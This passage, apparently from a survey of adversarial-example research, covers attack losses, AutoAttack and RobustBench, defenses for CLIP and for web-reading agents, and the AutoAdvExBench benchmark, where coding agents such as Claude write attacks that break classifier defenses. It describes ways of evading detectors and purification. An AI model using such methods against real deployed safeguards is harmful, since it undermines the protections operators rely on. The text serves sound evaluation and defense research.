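The loss in the second attack divides one difference between logits by another. In its untargeted form, with y as the correct class, it is

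$$-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 8 and the others have 3 and 1, the loss is −5/7. Logits of 800, 300 and 100 give the same value, so the oversized logits that had protected distilled networks make no difference.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) compares AutoAttack with FGSM, two versions of 100-step PGD, and SPSA. AutoAttack always left the lowest accuracy, and it also changed the ranking of defenses. A training method called MMA did best under some of the weaker attacks on several datasets, but under AutoAttack it scored 5.9 to 12.2 points below the paper's proposed method.

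To keep comparisons fair, RobustBench, the leaderboard based on AutoAttack, accepts only networks that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimization while classifying. These conditions exclude most of the mechanisms that had obfuscated gradients in 2018.

Outside those conditions, a fixed program can miss what an informed attacker would try. It won't replace a non-differentiable step with a smooth function or try to evade a detector. This still matters for recent defenses such as *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by detecting suspicious inputs and editing the model's response. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% under an attack that ignored the detector and 27.2% under one that also suppressed the detector's signal. Giving the suppression ten times as much weight weakened the attack, and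 accuracy rose to 34.7%. The 27.2% is therefore only the lowest accuracy from the few settings tried, and further tuning might reduce it.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests image-cleaning methods for AI agents that read web pages. When the attacker didn't know about the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added random noise. Accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1% when the attacker used BPDA against the compression and averaging against the noise.

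### Language models as attackers

A language model that reads a defense's code might be able to adapt an attack to it, even if a fixed program can't. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to measure this. They started from 612,495 papers, used a naive Bayes classifier and then GPT-4o to narrow these to 1,652 likely defenses, and selected 211 different ones with public code. Most of that code would not run after several hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defenses that had been rewritten for a Google self-study course to be short and easy to analyze.

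The agent receives the defense's code, 1,000 images and a standard budget, and has to produce altered images. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on them falls below half of its accuracy on the original images (its clean accuracy). A 100% success rate may be impossible under this rule. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest standard test, so a similar network would count as unbroken.

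General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so Carlini and colleagues split the work into four steps. The agent first gets the defense to classify an image, then makes the computation differentiable, then attacks it with FGSM, and finally extends the attack to PGD. In the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Of its 40 failures, 20 were at the first step.

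The agents had to find the relevant lines among thousands of others and cope with outdated software, which explains much of the gap between their results on research code and on course exercises. None of them broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that it didn't have. The remaining failures were more like those of human testers. Some agents produced a gradient that was useless for the attack and never worked out why.

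The table gives the success rates in the version that Carlini and colleagues published that July.

| Attacker | Simplified code | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models were almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses, so success on simplified code is a poor predictor of success on real defenses. Some of the defenses already had published breaks, which might have inflated the scores. In the March experiments, though, giving the agent the paper that described the attack didn't improve its results much. Carlini and colleagues cautioned that a successful attack in these tests may not refute the original defense, because they had simplified some implementations and might have chosen poor settings.

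Even so, agents that wrote their own attacks broke about 19 defenses, or 37%. This weakens the 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, though breaking some of those defenses may have required only connecting PGD correctly. The benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no scores for models from 2026 appear to have been published. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the 2025 figures probably understate what current agents could do.
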